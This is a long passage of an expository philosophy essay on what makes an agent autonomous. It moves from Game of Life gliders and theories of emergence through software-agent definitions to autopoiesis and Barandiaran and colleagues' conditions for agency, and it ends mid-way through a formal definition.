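# Criteria for autonomy in agents whose behaviour is not explicitly programmed

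## Programs whose behaviour no one wrote out, and who judges them

Autonomy is the capacity of a person, an organism or a machine to govern itself. Engineers use the word for machines that work without a human directing each step, while philosophers mostly keep it for agents that choose their own goals. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no agreed definition in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems out of software, robots and chemicals.

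The word "autonomy" is hardest to apply to programs that do things nobody wrote into them. A programmer may write rules for the parts of a system, or a procedure that evolves or trains it, and the whole system then does something that no line of the code describes. A designer or user usually still decides what counts as doing well, even though the behaviour looks like the program's own. It is also not obvious that a program that surprises its maker governs itself any more than one that does not. The simplest programs of this kind are cellular automata, which are small enough to work through with pencil and paper.

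### Cellular automata and the glider

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which updates its state by the same rule from the states of its neighbours. Time advances in steps, or ticks, and normally all the cells update at once. A designer specifies the shape of the grid, the states a cell can be in, which cells count as neighbours, and the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives the example of a row of pupils, each of whom wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her is wearing one now. If only one pupil, in the middle of a long row, starts with a hat, the next class has two hats, one on either side of her. The class after that has two again, further apart, and the next has four. When the classes are drawn as rows, one below another, they form a pattern of nested triangles that extends far beyond the two classmates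 each pupil looks at.

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970. Its grid is a flat sheet of squares without edges. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones, and is either alive or dead. The whole rule is this:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive.
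- Every other cell is dead at the next tick.

"Alive" and "dead" are only names for two states, and 1 and 0 would do as well.

A glider is a five-cell pattern that travels across this grid. Here it is over four ticks, with a hash for each living cell:

```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
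# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

Cells are labelled by row and column, so (2,3) is in the second row and third column. At tick 0, the top cell, (1,2), and the left end of the bottom row, (3,1), each have one living neighbour, so they are dead at tick 1. The other three living cells each have two or three living neighbours and survive. Two dead cells, (2,1) and (4,2), the latter just under the row of three, each touch exactly three living cells and come alive. The dead cell in the middle, (2,2), touches all five living cells, which is too many, so it stays dead. The remaining dead cells also stay dead because none touches more than two living cells.

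Each remaining tick also has two deaths and two births. At the second tick, (2,1) dies with one living neighbour and (3,2) dies with four, while (3,1) and (4,3) come alive. At the third, (2,3) and (3,1) die with one neighbour each, and (2,2) and (3,4) come alive. At the fourth, (2,2) dies with one neighbour and (3,3) with four, and (2,3) and (4,4) come alive. The pattern now has the same shape as at tick 0, but one row lower and one column further right. If the rest of the grid is empty, the cycle repeats forever and the pattern keeps moving diagonally.

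The rule refers only to one cell and a count of its neighbours, with no mention of a glider, a direction or a movement. The arrangement of live cells moves, but the cells themselves do not, and none of the five alive at the start stays alive through all four ticks.

### Emergence and surprise

This is usually called emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that follows from local rules even though nobody wrote it into them. This definition is loose, and attempts to tighten it differ widely.

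In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau considers how one could work the behaviour out. Wholes have many properties that their parts cannot have, such as the fluidity of a cup of water. Some of these properties are easy to derive. If all the points of a figure lie at the same distance from one point, for example, the figure is a circle. Bedau calls a property weakly emergent when it follows from the complete facts about the parts and their rule but can be derived only by simulation, which means stepping through the interactions tick by tick. One example is the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life. It throws out debris and gliders, and nobody can tell from the starting pattern whether it will grow for ever. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 ticks. Under a different rule, which Bedau calls Spreading Life, a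 cell comes alive as soon as it has a living neighbour and never dies, so it is obvious without running the program that a single living cell will grow into an ever larger square.

Weak emergence is a fact about the system and does not depend on human limits. Bedau imagines a calculator many orders of magnitude faster than any person, and it too would have to go through the 1,103 ticks. If someone found a short cut, that would show that the property had never been weakly emergent. Bedau allows that weak emergence comes in degrees, and the glider seems to rank rather low, because once a person has worked out four ticks by hand, simple arithmetic gives its position on an empty grid at any later time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to find a cellular automaton that determines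 whether a row holds more black cells or more white ones. They can predict its result by following a few moving boundaries instead of every cell, so by Bedau's definition the result is not emergent, although the rule for a single cell contains nothing about majorities.

The word "autonomy" in Bedau's title may mislead, because it describes explanations rather than agents. Some patterns in the Game of Life, known as glider guns, send out gliders at regular intervals. Suppose that a gun sends out six evenly spaced gliders, and that six more happen to leave a heap of irregular debris. The only explanation for the gliders from the debris is the history of each cell involved. The gliders from the gun can also be explained by the kind of gun it is, since any other gun of that kind would have sent out the same stream, whatever its cells had been doing. Bedau concludes that such explanations pick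 out real structure. That may well be right, but the same is true of explanations of traffic jams, which do not govern themselves in any sense that matters here.

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, go the other way and put the observer into the definition deliberately. Their model is Turing's test for machine intelligence, which also relies on a human judge. A system shows emergent behaviour if it meets three conditions:

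- **Design.** A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
- **Observation.** An observer who knows the design fully describes the behaviour of the whole over time, in a language L2.
- **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between them is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

For the glider, L1 has cells and neighbour counts, and L2 has gliders and diagonals. Ronald and colleagues try several other cases, including simulated wasps that each lay bricks according to a lookup table of nearby brick arrangements. The wasps pass, since together they build nests much like real ones. A robot that follows walls by combining wall-seeking with obstacle avoidance fails, on the ground that anyone who knows the two parts can readily deduce the result. In their view, a flock of simulated birds, each steering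 by three rules about its near neighbours, was a clear case of emergence when it appeared in 1987. It may no longer pass, even though the rules are the same, because its wide use in computer graphics has made it familiar to observers.

Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, object to making surprise a condition of emergence, using the glider as their example. If surprise is required, a glider is emergent only the first time someone sees it, and not even then if they have already been told what to expect. They would instead require novelty, meaning that a description of the whole needs concepts that the description of the parts lacks. Ronald and colleagues partly answer this objection by considering how quickly the surprise wears off, which reflects how hard it is to connect the rules with the behaviour. This makes the test more consistent, but they accept that the verdict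 still depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

Surprise therefore cannot be a criterion of autonomy, because it depends on who is watching. A run of the Game of Life may surprise a newcomer but not an experienced observer. If surprise made a program autonomous, the same run would be autonomous for one and not for the other, with every cell in the same state. Surprise may be a reason to look for autonomy, but it is a poor one because people are so easily surprised. Ronald and colleagues note that when a bank's accounting program starts to do "its own thing", the programmer expects to work overtime debugging it.

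This objection does not apply to weak emergence, which does not depend on anyone's expectations, but weak emergence does not establish autonomy either. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, grants that self-organisation (order that arises from local interactions without central direction) helps make sense of behaviour that an agent generates itself. But certain chemical reactions and slime moulds also organise themselves, and Wheeler concludes that self-organisation is not sufficient for an agent's autonomy.

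### Two senses of autonomy

The further criteria an agent must meet depend on which kind of autonomy is meant. Engineers mean operational autonomy, the capacity to act without moment-to-moment human direction. Totschnig's *Fully autonomous AI* gives the example of a self-driving car, which drives through traffic without a human driver but has a purpose set in advance, to get from one place to another safely and efficiently. Philosophers since Kant have meant something stronger, giving oneself the law, in line with the word's Greek roots. This is full autonomy, the capacity to act by standards that are the agent's own.

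Developers can raise or lower an agent's operational autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a five-level framework, treats this level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. It is much less clear that a developer could give an agent full autonomy in the same way, since a law given by someone else does not seem to be one's own. Totschnig argues that an artificial agent could nevertheless become fully autonomous. Totschnig disputes the prevailing view that no agent would rationally change its final goal because doing so would work against its current one, and thinks this view rests on doubtful assumptions about what goals are.

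The two senses differ in the kind of norm they involve, where a norm is a standard by which behaviour can succeed or fail. An imposed norm holds only because a designer, user or observer applies it. If no one cared whether the car arrived, ending up in a ditch would not count as failure. An agent's own norm holds for it whether or not anyone else applies it. The usual candidate for an agent with such a norm is a living thing, which dies if it fails to feed. Animals did not choose that standard, so a norm can be an agent's own without being chosen. Totschnig adds a further requirement for full autonomy, that the agent decide its own goal.

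### Three questions

It helps, then, to ask three separate things about any agent:

1. Where does the behaviour come from? Someone may have written it out, or it may follow from local rules, evolution or training that nowhere describe it.
2. Who checks it? The agent may register for itself how it is doing, or only somebody outside may do so.
3. Where does the standard come from? The norm may be imposed or the agent's own.

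The first question belongs to the debate about emergence. The other two follow *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, in which Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask separately, for each AI method, whether the agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria of success come from the agent or from outside.

Suppose a programmer codes a thermostat controller by hand to switch the heating on when the room is more than half a degree below the set temperature, and off when it is more than half a degree above. The programmer wrote out the behaviour, but the controller does the checking, comparing the actual temperature with the target at every reading. This checking is limited, since it doesn't assess whether last week's switching was wasteful. Rafiee and Sutton grant that control systems register deviations from a target and can distinguish getting closer from getting further away. They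 add that the target comes from outside, which in this case means from whoever turned the dial. If that person turns it from 20 degrees to 5, the controller will maintain the new temperature just as reliably.

A glider in the Game of Life travels across the grid, though nobody wrote its travelling into the rule. Nothing in the grid compares its course with anything, so only an observer can check whether it is on track. People can also supply a standard for it. Streams of gliders can serve as signals in a computer built inside the Game of Life, and a glider that fails to arrive is then a fault by the standard of whoever designed the circuit. It is harder to say whether a glider could have a norm of its own, such as staying in existence. An exact analysis of what destroys it bears on that question, but the fact that nobody wrote its behaviour does not settle it.

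The philosopher Daniel Dennett would disagree with part of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that gliders truly avoid eaters, which are patterns that destroy gliders and survive the encounter, and that human avoidance differs only in complexity, not in kind. Even if he is right, calling this avoidance treats the collision as bad for the glider. That raises the third question again, because we still have to explain what makes the collision bad, other than an observer's way of talking.

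Evolved machines can serve a purpose imposed by people even when no one has written out their behaviour. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear litter from office floors at night. It picks up 72 per cent of the litter it finds, following strange paths that the engineer cannot fully explain, and it remains surprising even while it works as intended. Yet it was the company president who wanted clean floors. Ronald and Sipper note that the fitness function, the score by which an evolutionary algorithm selects, is usually stated in the observer's language L2.

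Suppose an engineer replaces the thermostat's hand-written code with a small neural network trained to switch the heating at exactly the same moments. The first answer changes because nobody has written out the two branches. The second and third stay the same because the network still responds to the gap between the reading and the set temperature, and the householder still turns the dial.

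## Definitions that ask only for independent action

Many definitions of an autonomous agent require little more than what a thermostat does when it maintains, without further help, the temperature a householder has set. They require a system to act without someone directing each step, but they do not specify who decides what it should achieve. A system whose behaviour nobody explicitly programmed can therefore qualify even when other people judge its success.

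### Goals that someone else designed

Several of these definitions date from the mid-1990s, when researchers were arguing about what distinguishes a software agent from an ordinary program. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave one in 1995, which Franklin and Graesser quote in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996). Maes defines autonomous agents as computational systems that sense and act autonomously in a complex, changing environment, and by doing so achieve the goals or carry out the tasks "for which they are designed". The goals and tasks are therefore imposed on the agent, and its autonomy lies in how it meets them. This definition suits an engineer who wants to delegate a task that nobody can plan in detail. But it doesn't explain what autonomy is, because it uses the word "autonomously".

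Wooldridge and Jennings explained in the same year that autonomous agents "operate without the direct intervention of humans or others" and have some control over their actions and internal state. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reproduces the passage. This definition is very nearly operational autonomy, and it includes some simple devices. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, reports that Jennings and Wooldridge count a thermostat as an autonomous agent, along with background programs such as xbiff, which shows a user when new mail arrives.

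Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would at least exclude the average program. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify because the payslips it produces do not normally affect its next input, and after one run it stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker started from a menu fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects the text as the writer types might qualify. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

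Franklin and Graesser count both evolved drives, as in animals, and goals designed in by another agent as an agent's "own agenda", so an agent can have one without having standards of its own. They accept that a thermostat and a bacterium therefore satisfy every condition, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". The thermostat's agenda is its own only in the sense that it operates inside the device, so nobody has to supply it again at each reading. The definition requires so little that their example program Sumpy, which tidies a computer's file system, counts as an autonomous agent, as does each of its four parts. One part moves through the directories, and the others compress files, make backups and put the program to sleep when the computer is busy.

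Franklin and Graesser concede that their class is too large to be useful, and they expect others to narrow it by adding properties such as learning. More recent definitions have narrowed it without restricting where an agent's goals come from. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires a lasting effect on the environment and a record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. It excludes purely reactive systems, probably including thermostats, but allows an agent's objectives to be "externally specified or internally generated".

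### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, leave goals out of the definition altogether. They want to be able to say that a machine has done good or evil without first settling whether it has a mind, free will or responsibility. They propose three criteria:

- **Interactivity.** The system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
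- **Autonomy.** The system can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability.** The system can change the rules by which it changes its state.

Let *s* be the state of the system, *x* the input from outside and *f* the rule that gives the next state, *f*(*s*, *x*). The system is interactive if different inputs can lead to different next states, autonomous if *s* can change without input, and adaptable if interaction with its environment can change *f* itself.

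All three criteria apply only at a level of abstraction, which is the set of features chosen to describe a system. That choice can decide whether the system meets the criteria. One example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes in the early 1960s to play noughts and crosses. It has a matchbox for each of about 300 positions, containing beads whose colours stand for the possible moves. On each turn, the operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position, and Menace plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the chosen bead from each box used. After a drawn game, the operator adds one more bead of the same colour to each box used, and after a win, three more.

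Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose moves unpredictably, but cannot see it learn. At that level it is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable. Over a long series of games its play improves, so at the tournament level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. Someone who also looks into the boxes sees a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. At this level the bead counts are part of the state *s*, the enlarged rule never changes, and Menace is not an agent. Whether a neural network that learns in use counts as an agent likewise depends on whether the description includes its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

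This resembles the test of surprise, since knowing how the machine works can again overturn the verdict. Floridi and Sanders's criteria are more consistent, because two people who choose the same level of abstraction must agree, however surprised either of them is. But the criteria don't measure success. Menace's operator chooses to remove beads after a loss. Under the opposite policy, Menace would learn to lose and would score exactly as before on interactivity, autonomy and adaptability.

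Tollon (2019), in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, argues that engineers should not call the systems they design autonomous. The argument is directed at Johnson and Noorman's account of machine agency, but it also applies to Floridi and Sanders's criteria. Tollon understands "autonomous" much as they do, as the ability to change state without direct outside causes, and equates this with independence from human control. Developers prepare a system, run it, find an error, repair it and run it again. The system's competence comes from both the developers' work and the runs, so the part that humans control cannot be clearly separated from the part that they do not. Tollon allows that "autonomous" may still fit our descriptions of the finished system.

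Tollon's argument is a good reason to credit developers with much of what a system can do, but a weaker reason to deny that the system acts independently. A self-driving car that goes back to the workshop every evening may still have driven all day without help. The argument concerns where the behaviour came from, whereas the autonomy criterion concerns what happens once the system is running.

Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back* gives another counterexample, the arm of an octopus. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms. When an arm fetches an object, its own nerves determine where it bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that the arm is interactive, autonomous and adaptable but not an agent, because we can make sense of its movements only as part of what the whole octopus is doing. The same would apply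 to a car's navigation system that reroutes around an obstacle without informing the driver, since it meets all three criteria but the driver entered the destination.

Floridi and Sanders could reply that the arm is an agent at the level of the arm, just as Menace is one at the level of the tournament. The reply is consistent and leaves them with a useful way to ask which component of a system produced some good or harm. It also means that an agent in their sense may work entirely for something else.

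### Boden's three aspects of control

The definitions so far apply whether or not anyone explicitly programmed the behaviour. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gives this distinction some weight in an analysis that Wheeler takes as a starting point. She treats autonomy as control over oneself, which does not require control over every cause. For example, a footballer taking a free kick cannot control the wind but can allow for it and even exploit it. Boden distinguishes three aspects of such control.

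**Experience.** An agent is more autonomous the more its own past has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, as opposed to mechanisms that were complete at its "birth". Two agents that start out identical may later respond differently to the same event because they have had different histories. A thermostat controller that learned only in the factory would have little autonomy by this criterion, since every copy behaves alike. If each copy went on learning in its own house, their behaviour would diverge and they would acquire individuality in Boden's sense, though each might still be learning to please its householder.

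**Self-generation.** An agent is also more autonomous the more it generates these mechanisms itself instead of receiving them from a designer. Boden has emergent self-organisation in mind here, rather than learning. In Craig Reynolds's simulation of flocking, each bird follows three local rules, which are roughly to avoid getting too close to the birds around it, to avoid getting too far from them, and to move at about their speed. The resulting flock can pass obstacles and hold together, although no bird leads it and the program does not describe its path.

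Emergent behaviour, such as the movement of a self-organising flock, is a candidate for behaviour that a system produces from within. The designer doesn't control the flock's path through a central program, and the surroundings don't dictate its every turn. Boden is especially interested in hierarchies, where the parts that organise themselves into a higher layer have themselves emerged from a lower one.

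Wheeler's point that some chemical reactions organise themselves without being agents still applies, and the flock gives two more reasons for caution. First, Reynolds wrote the three rules, though he did not specify the path. Second, the order is a property of the flock, but only the individual birds in the simulation sense and steer, and each only follows its rules.

**Reflection.** Finally, an agent is more autonomous the more it can examine its own mechanisms and selectively change them. The model case is a person who thinks consciously about a habit and decides to drop it. Wheeler, writing before today's language models, suggests that the best artificial examples come from classical AI, whose programs work with explicit, language-like rules. A flock lacks this ability because its birds never revise how closely they follow one another, however complicated their movements become.

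Each of these aspects comes in degrees, so autonomy does too. Wheeler treats them as the axes of a three-dimensional "autonomy space" in which every system has a position. This fits the ordinary view that a dog is more autonomous than a thermostat and less autonomous than an adult human. One system is clearly more autonomous than another if it scores at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one, but not all systems can be ranked this way. A flock scores higher on self-generation than a hand-written program that can edit its own rules, but lower on reflection, and Wheeler gives no rule for how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Wheeler also thinks that high scores are not enough for full autonomy, which would require an agent to arrive at its own plan of life.

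Sanchis objects that the definitions of the 1990s apply to the agent as a whole. Even people do not control all their actions and internal states, yet nobody seriously denies that they have some autonomy. Sanchis therefore asks whether an agent is autonomous with regard to a single attribute, such as mobility, and the answer is yes or no. To try the idea out, Sanchis built a program that travels between computers on a network and collects the names of the people logged in. One component selects a travel plan, either a round tour or a jump to a random machine. A second component may overrule it by chance, or end the run. Sanchis writes that the agent would be "a simple program" without the random component, and chaotic if it had only that component.

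Chance makes the program harder to command, but it provides no standard for judging one route better than another, and the user still wants the list of names. People also sometimes leave a decision to chance, as when tennis players spin a racket to decide who serves. Wheeler, following Dennett, treats this as a use of autonomy, but the players, unlike the program, have a reason for giving up control.

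### Goals as a means of prediction

Dennett's own account of goals starts from the person trying to predict a system. That person can use the laws of physics, what the system's makers designed it to do, or what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means assuming that the system has beliefs and goals and will act rationally on them. Few people could work out a chess program's next move from its circuits, but anyone who knows the game can expect it to save its queen. According to Dennett, if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and there is no deeper fact about the matter. A thermostat just about qualifies, but a lectern does not, because we learn nothing new by assuming that it wants to stay where it is.

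The view is attractive for evolved and trained systems. A human reader may learn very little from their code, while guessing their goals often works well. The stance also applies equally whether or not anyone wrote out the behaviour.

The difficulty is that it seems to let the observer set the standard. Suppose the litter robot that Ronald and Sipper imagine always leaves paper behind and collects everything else. One observer says that the robot wants to collect litter and fails with paper. Another says that it wants to collect everything except paper and succeeds completely. The second description predicts the robot's behaviour better. But if we always choose the goal that best fits the behaviour, hardly anything the robot does will count as a failure. If we prefer the first description, it is probably because we know what the company president wanted.

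Dennett answers part of this. He argues that the patterns the intentional stance picks out are real, and that someone who predicted everything from physics would miss them. It is therefore an objective fact that some attributions of goals work and others do not. But this does not show that success matters to the robot independently of anyone's description. Dennett himself describes a vending machine built to accept American quarters, for which accepting a worthless slug is a mistake. If its owner moves it to Panama to collect a local coin that it cannot tell from a quarter, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although the mechanism has not changed.

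Dennett concludes from this that people are in the same position as machines, with natural selection in place of the owner. If he is right, lacking norms of its own cannot count against a machine, because nobody has such norms in the required sense. Anyone who disagrees has to show how an agent's own organisation could determine what counts as its failure.

### Nobody with a mandate

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, defines autonomy by whether anyone else has authority over the agent. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it. A mandate is an authorisation that sets out what the agent may do on that person's behalf, and the person can revoke it. If nobody holds one, the agent is autonomous, "even if its goals originally came from outside". By this definition, a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, while a coding agent that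 completes a task for a developer is delegated.

Ferreira distinguishes holding an agent's mandate from owning the agent. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, but neither affects whether the agent is autonomous. For example, a vendor may run an agent while a customer holds the mandate. The distinction helps decide who must answer for what the agent does. This is the holder of the mandate if there is one, and otherwise the owner.

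This definition gives odd results as a criterion of self-government. Under it, the game-playing program is autonomous even though its programmers decided what counts as winning. If the developer withdraws the coding agent's mandate but the owner leaves the agent running with the same goal, it becomes autonomous without any change to its program. Conversely, a human assistant who acts for an employer under a revocable mandate would count as delegated, however firmly she held to her own standards.

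Nobody holds a mandate over a stone, so a definition that required only the absence of authority would also count a stone as autonomous. Ferreira avoids this consequence by first requiring that a system be an agent. To be an agent, it must have perception, intent, constraints on what it may do, feedback, and some way of weighing what matters in the situation.

### A thermostat, a flock and a glider

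The definitions give different results even for very simple systems. The entries below come from applying each definition's wording to an ordinary thermostat, Reynolds's flock and a glider in the Game of Life, except for Franklin and Graesser's own verdict on the thermostat.

| Definition | Thermostat | Simulated flock | Glider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maes | Doubtful: it has a designed goal, but a room is hardly a complex environment | Yes for each bird | No: it has no sensors, even when an engineer uses it as a signal |
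| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes for each bird, and arguably for the flock | Only if a cell's counting of neighbours is sensing and travelling is an agenda |
| Floridi and Sanders | No: interactive only | No: interactive and autonomous, but its rules never change | No: interactive and autonomous, but its rule never changes |
| Boden | Almost none of any aspect | Some self-generation, no learning or reflection | A little self-generation at most |
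| Dennett | Yes, just about | Yes for each bird, more roughly for the flock | Barely: on an empty grid, arithmetic predicts its path just as well |
| Ferreira | No: it does not weigh what matters | No, for the same reason | No, although nobody holds a mandate over it |

The glider is autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense and the thermostat is not, because the glider passes through its four shapes on an empty grid without any outside prompt, while the thermostat switches only when the temperature crosses a threshold. Yet of the two, only the thermostat compares its situation with a target and acts on the difference. Adding a timer that lowered the heating at eleven each night would make the thermostat autonomous in their sense too, even though the householder would set both the timer and the target temperature.

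## The argument that an agent's norms must come from its own organisation

When a bacterium that lives on sugar runs out of it, the chemical reactions that make up the bacterium slow down and stop, and the bacterium ceases to exist. Running out of sugar is bad for it even if nobody has set it a target. A thermostat controller's existence, by contrast, does not depend on the temperature of the room. Several philosophers and biologists conclude from such cases that an agent's norms must come from its own organisation. Their argument starts with what makes something a single thing, and only then considers what that thing does.

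### Borrowed and owned identity

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes at length a 1968 essay in which the philosopher Hans Jonas compared the identity of artefacts with that of organisms. A clock remains the same clock through many repairs because people remember it and go on treating it as the same one. Jonas argued that the clock's identity therefore depends on the identity of those people. An organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject", so a stray cat is the same cat today as yesterday even if nobody has kept track of it.

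Barandiaran and colleagues argue that some agents must distinguish themselves from their surroundings. An observer can group a table, a lamp and a computer together as a "workplace", but only the observer's interests separate them from the rest of the office. Bolts hold a robot together more firmly, but what counts as the robot working as a whole still depends on a designer's purposes. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

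This regress shows that not every identity can be borrowed, but a single self-made identity is enough to stop it. A robot with a borrowed identity could still be an agent, as long as the people who gave it that identity had identities of their own. To exclude the robot, the argument needs a further reason why something with a borrowed identity cannot have norms of its own.

Jonas finds that reason in metabolism. Unlike a stone, an organism lasts only as long as it keeps replacing the matter it consists of. Jonas calls this "needful freedom" because the organism does not depend on any particular portion of matter but cannot do without a supply. It therefore has to do something in order to exist, and it may fail to do it. On this view, whether it succeeds or fails does not depend on how anyone describes it.

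The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela reached a similar picture in the early 1970s by asking what a living cell is. Their answer was autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes produces components that keep the network going and give it a boundary. Varela later generalised the idea beyond biology and called the general property autonomy, meaning a self-maintaining organisation whose processes keep one another going and would run down if separated. According to Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, Maturana and Varela originally wanted to explain organisms without mentioning purposes. Varela moved closer to Kant's description of organisms as natural purposes only at the end of his life.

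A self-maintaining organisation has a boundary that does not depend on an observer's interests. If several chemical reactions produce one another's ingredients in a cycle, any reaction either belongs to the cycle or does not. *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (Di Paolo and Iizuka, 2007) includes such an organisation in its definition of an autonomous system and adds that the system must be precarious, meaning that each of its processes would die out without the others.

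Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that a system that "has no say" in its own organisation follows its designer's laws as a train follows a track, however adaptive it is. A thermostat, for example, might learn when a household gets up, which rooms people use and how fast the house cools, and arrive at a heating schedule that no engineer foresaw. But nothing it learns can change its purpose, because its learning plays no part in making or maintaining the device. Di Paolo and Iizuka call this a functional limit, imposed from outside, and distinguish it from the physical limits that organisms also have. They conclude that a system can make its own laws only if it can build itself at some level.

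Di Paolo and Iizuka ask only that a system's limits result partly from its own activity. A bacterium does not choose its organisation, which it inherits from a parent cell, but it meets this requirement by continually rebuilding what it inherited. "Having a say" is a rather grand phrase for this, because the system only has to help produce its limits, not consent to them. They do not think the argument rules out artificial autonomy. A designer could set up the conditions in which a self-maintaining organisation forms, instead of specifying the finished system.

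### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues turned these ideas into a definition. They complain that earlier definitions, including Franklin and Graesser's, rely on words such as "sense", "act" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They start from a description that hardly anyone would dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. From this they draw three necessary and jointly sufficient conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

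Individuality means that the system itself, and not an observer, distinguishes it from its surroundings. This is the condition that Jonas's argument supports.

Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is hard to define exactly because each influences the other, and a physical description does not identify either as the one that acts. Defining the agent as the side that supplies the energy is a problem for cases like a gliding bird. The wind carries the bird, which steers with slight movements of its wings, yet gliding towards a target still seems to be something the bird does. Another possible definition is that the agent is the side whose changes regularly come first. Statistical measures could detect this, but they would hardly distinguish someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls off it, because the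 two differ only for a split second before gravity and air resistance govern both descents in the same way.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker notion, which they call modulation. Let *S* be the state of the agent and *E* the state of the environment. Let *Q* be the set of conditions and constraints under which the two interact, and let *p* stand for some of these conditions at a given time:

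```
dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp    = H_T(S)        with p in Q
```

The first two equations give the rates at which the agent and environment change, and each rate depends on both states. These equations are symmetrical, since exchanging *S* and *E* leaves their form the same. The third equation breaks the symmetry because, in it, the agent's own state changes some of the conditions of the interaction for a limited time *T*.

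A diver standing at the edge of a cliff is interacting with solid rock. A sequence of muscle movements, which are changes in *S*, takes her off the rock and into free fall, and this shift is the change in *p*. If a gust had blown her off, *p* would also have changed, but the wind would have caused the change. If she had made the same movements ten metres from the edge, she would only have hopped, so an action also depends on the rest of *Q*.

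These equations do not exclude a thermostat, which changes the supply of heat according to its own state. They also often let the modeller treat the same quantity as either a condition *p* or another variable. Barandiaran and colleagues admit this and want a more principled measure. Until there is one, the definition still depends in this respect on an observer's choice, which it was meant to avoid.

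The normativity condition excludes movements that a system produces but that don't succeed or fail by any standard of its own. A Parkinson's tremor, for example, comes from a person's own nerves and muscles, but it is not something the person does. Barandiaran and colleagues contrast agents with planets, which cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. An agent regulates its interactions with its environment and can fail to do so. Behaviour does not meet the condition merely because observers judge it adequate by their own standards.

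They apply the three conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to a norm of its own? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
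| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas has no boundary except the walls of the container. In passive osmosis, water crosses the cell's membrane because the concentrations on the two sides differ. This may benefit the cell, but the cell's organisation does not cause it. Moreno and colleagues discuss a cell that meets a similar need by its own work, pumping ions out through its membrane to avoid bursting. The kitten must stay within a certain temperature range to survive, so the warmth satisfies a norm that its own body sets, but it is the mother who moves the kitten closer. The bacterium meets all the conditions because its metabolism drives the swimming, and the swimming finds food for the metabolism.

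The cognitive scientist Fred Cummins has used the kitten to argue against the definition. If an observer treats the cats as one system, he argues, the movement comes from inside it, all three conditions hold, and the feline family is an agent. Tomczyk (2024), who reports this argument in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, accepts it and concludes that where an agent begins and ends depends partly on the observer's perspective. The objection is less damaging than it looks, however, because the mother would live on without the kitten. An observer may group any two animals together, but these two are not a network whose parts would all run down if separated. Cases in which neither partner can live alone, such as some symbioses, are harder, and there it may be right to say that the pair is an individual too.

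### The definition clause by clause

The three conditions describe what an agent is like. Barandiaran and colleagues also want to say what kind of organisation would produce these properties. Their formal definition concerns a system *S*, an environment *E* and a particular coupling *C*, which is one of the ways in which the two interact. *S* is an agent for *C* if and only if it meets both of the following conditions, slightly reworded here:

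1. *S* is an open autonomous system in *E*.
   - 1.1. *S* is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Isolated from the network, any of them would tend to run down.
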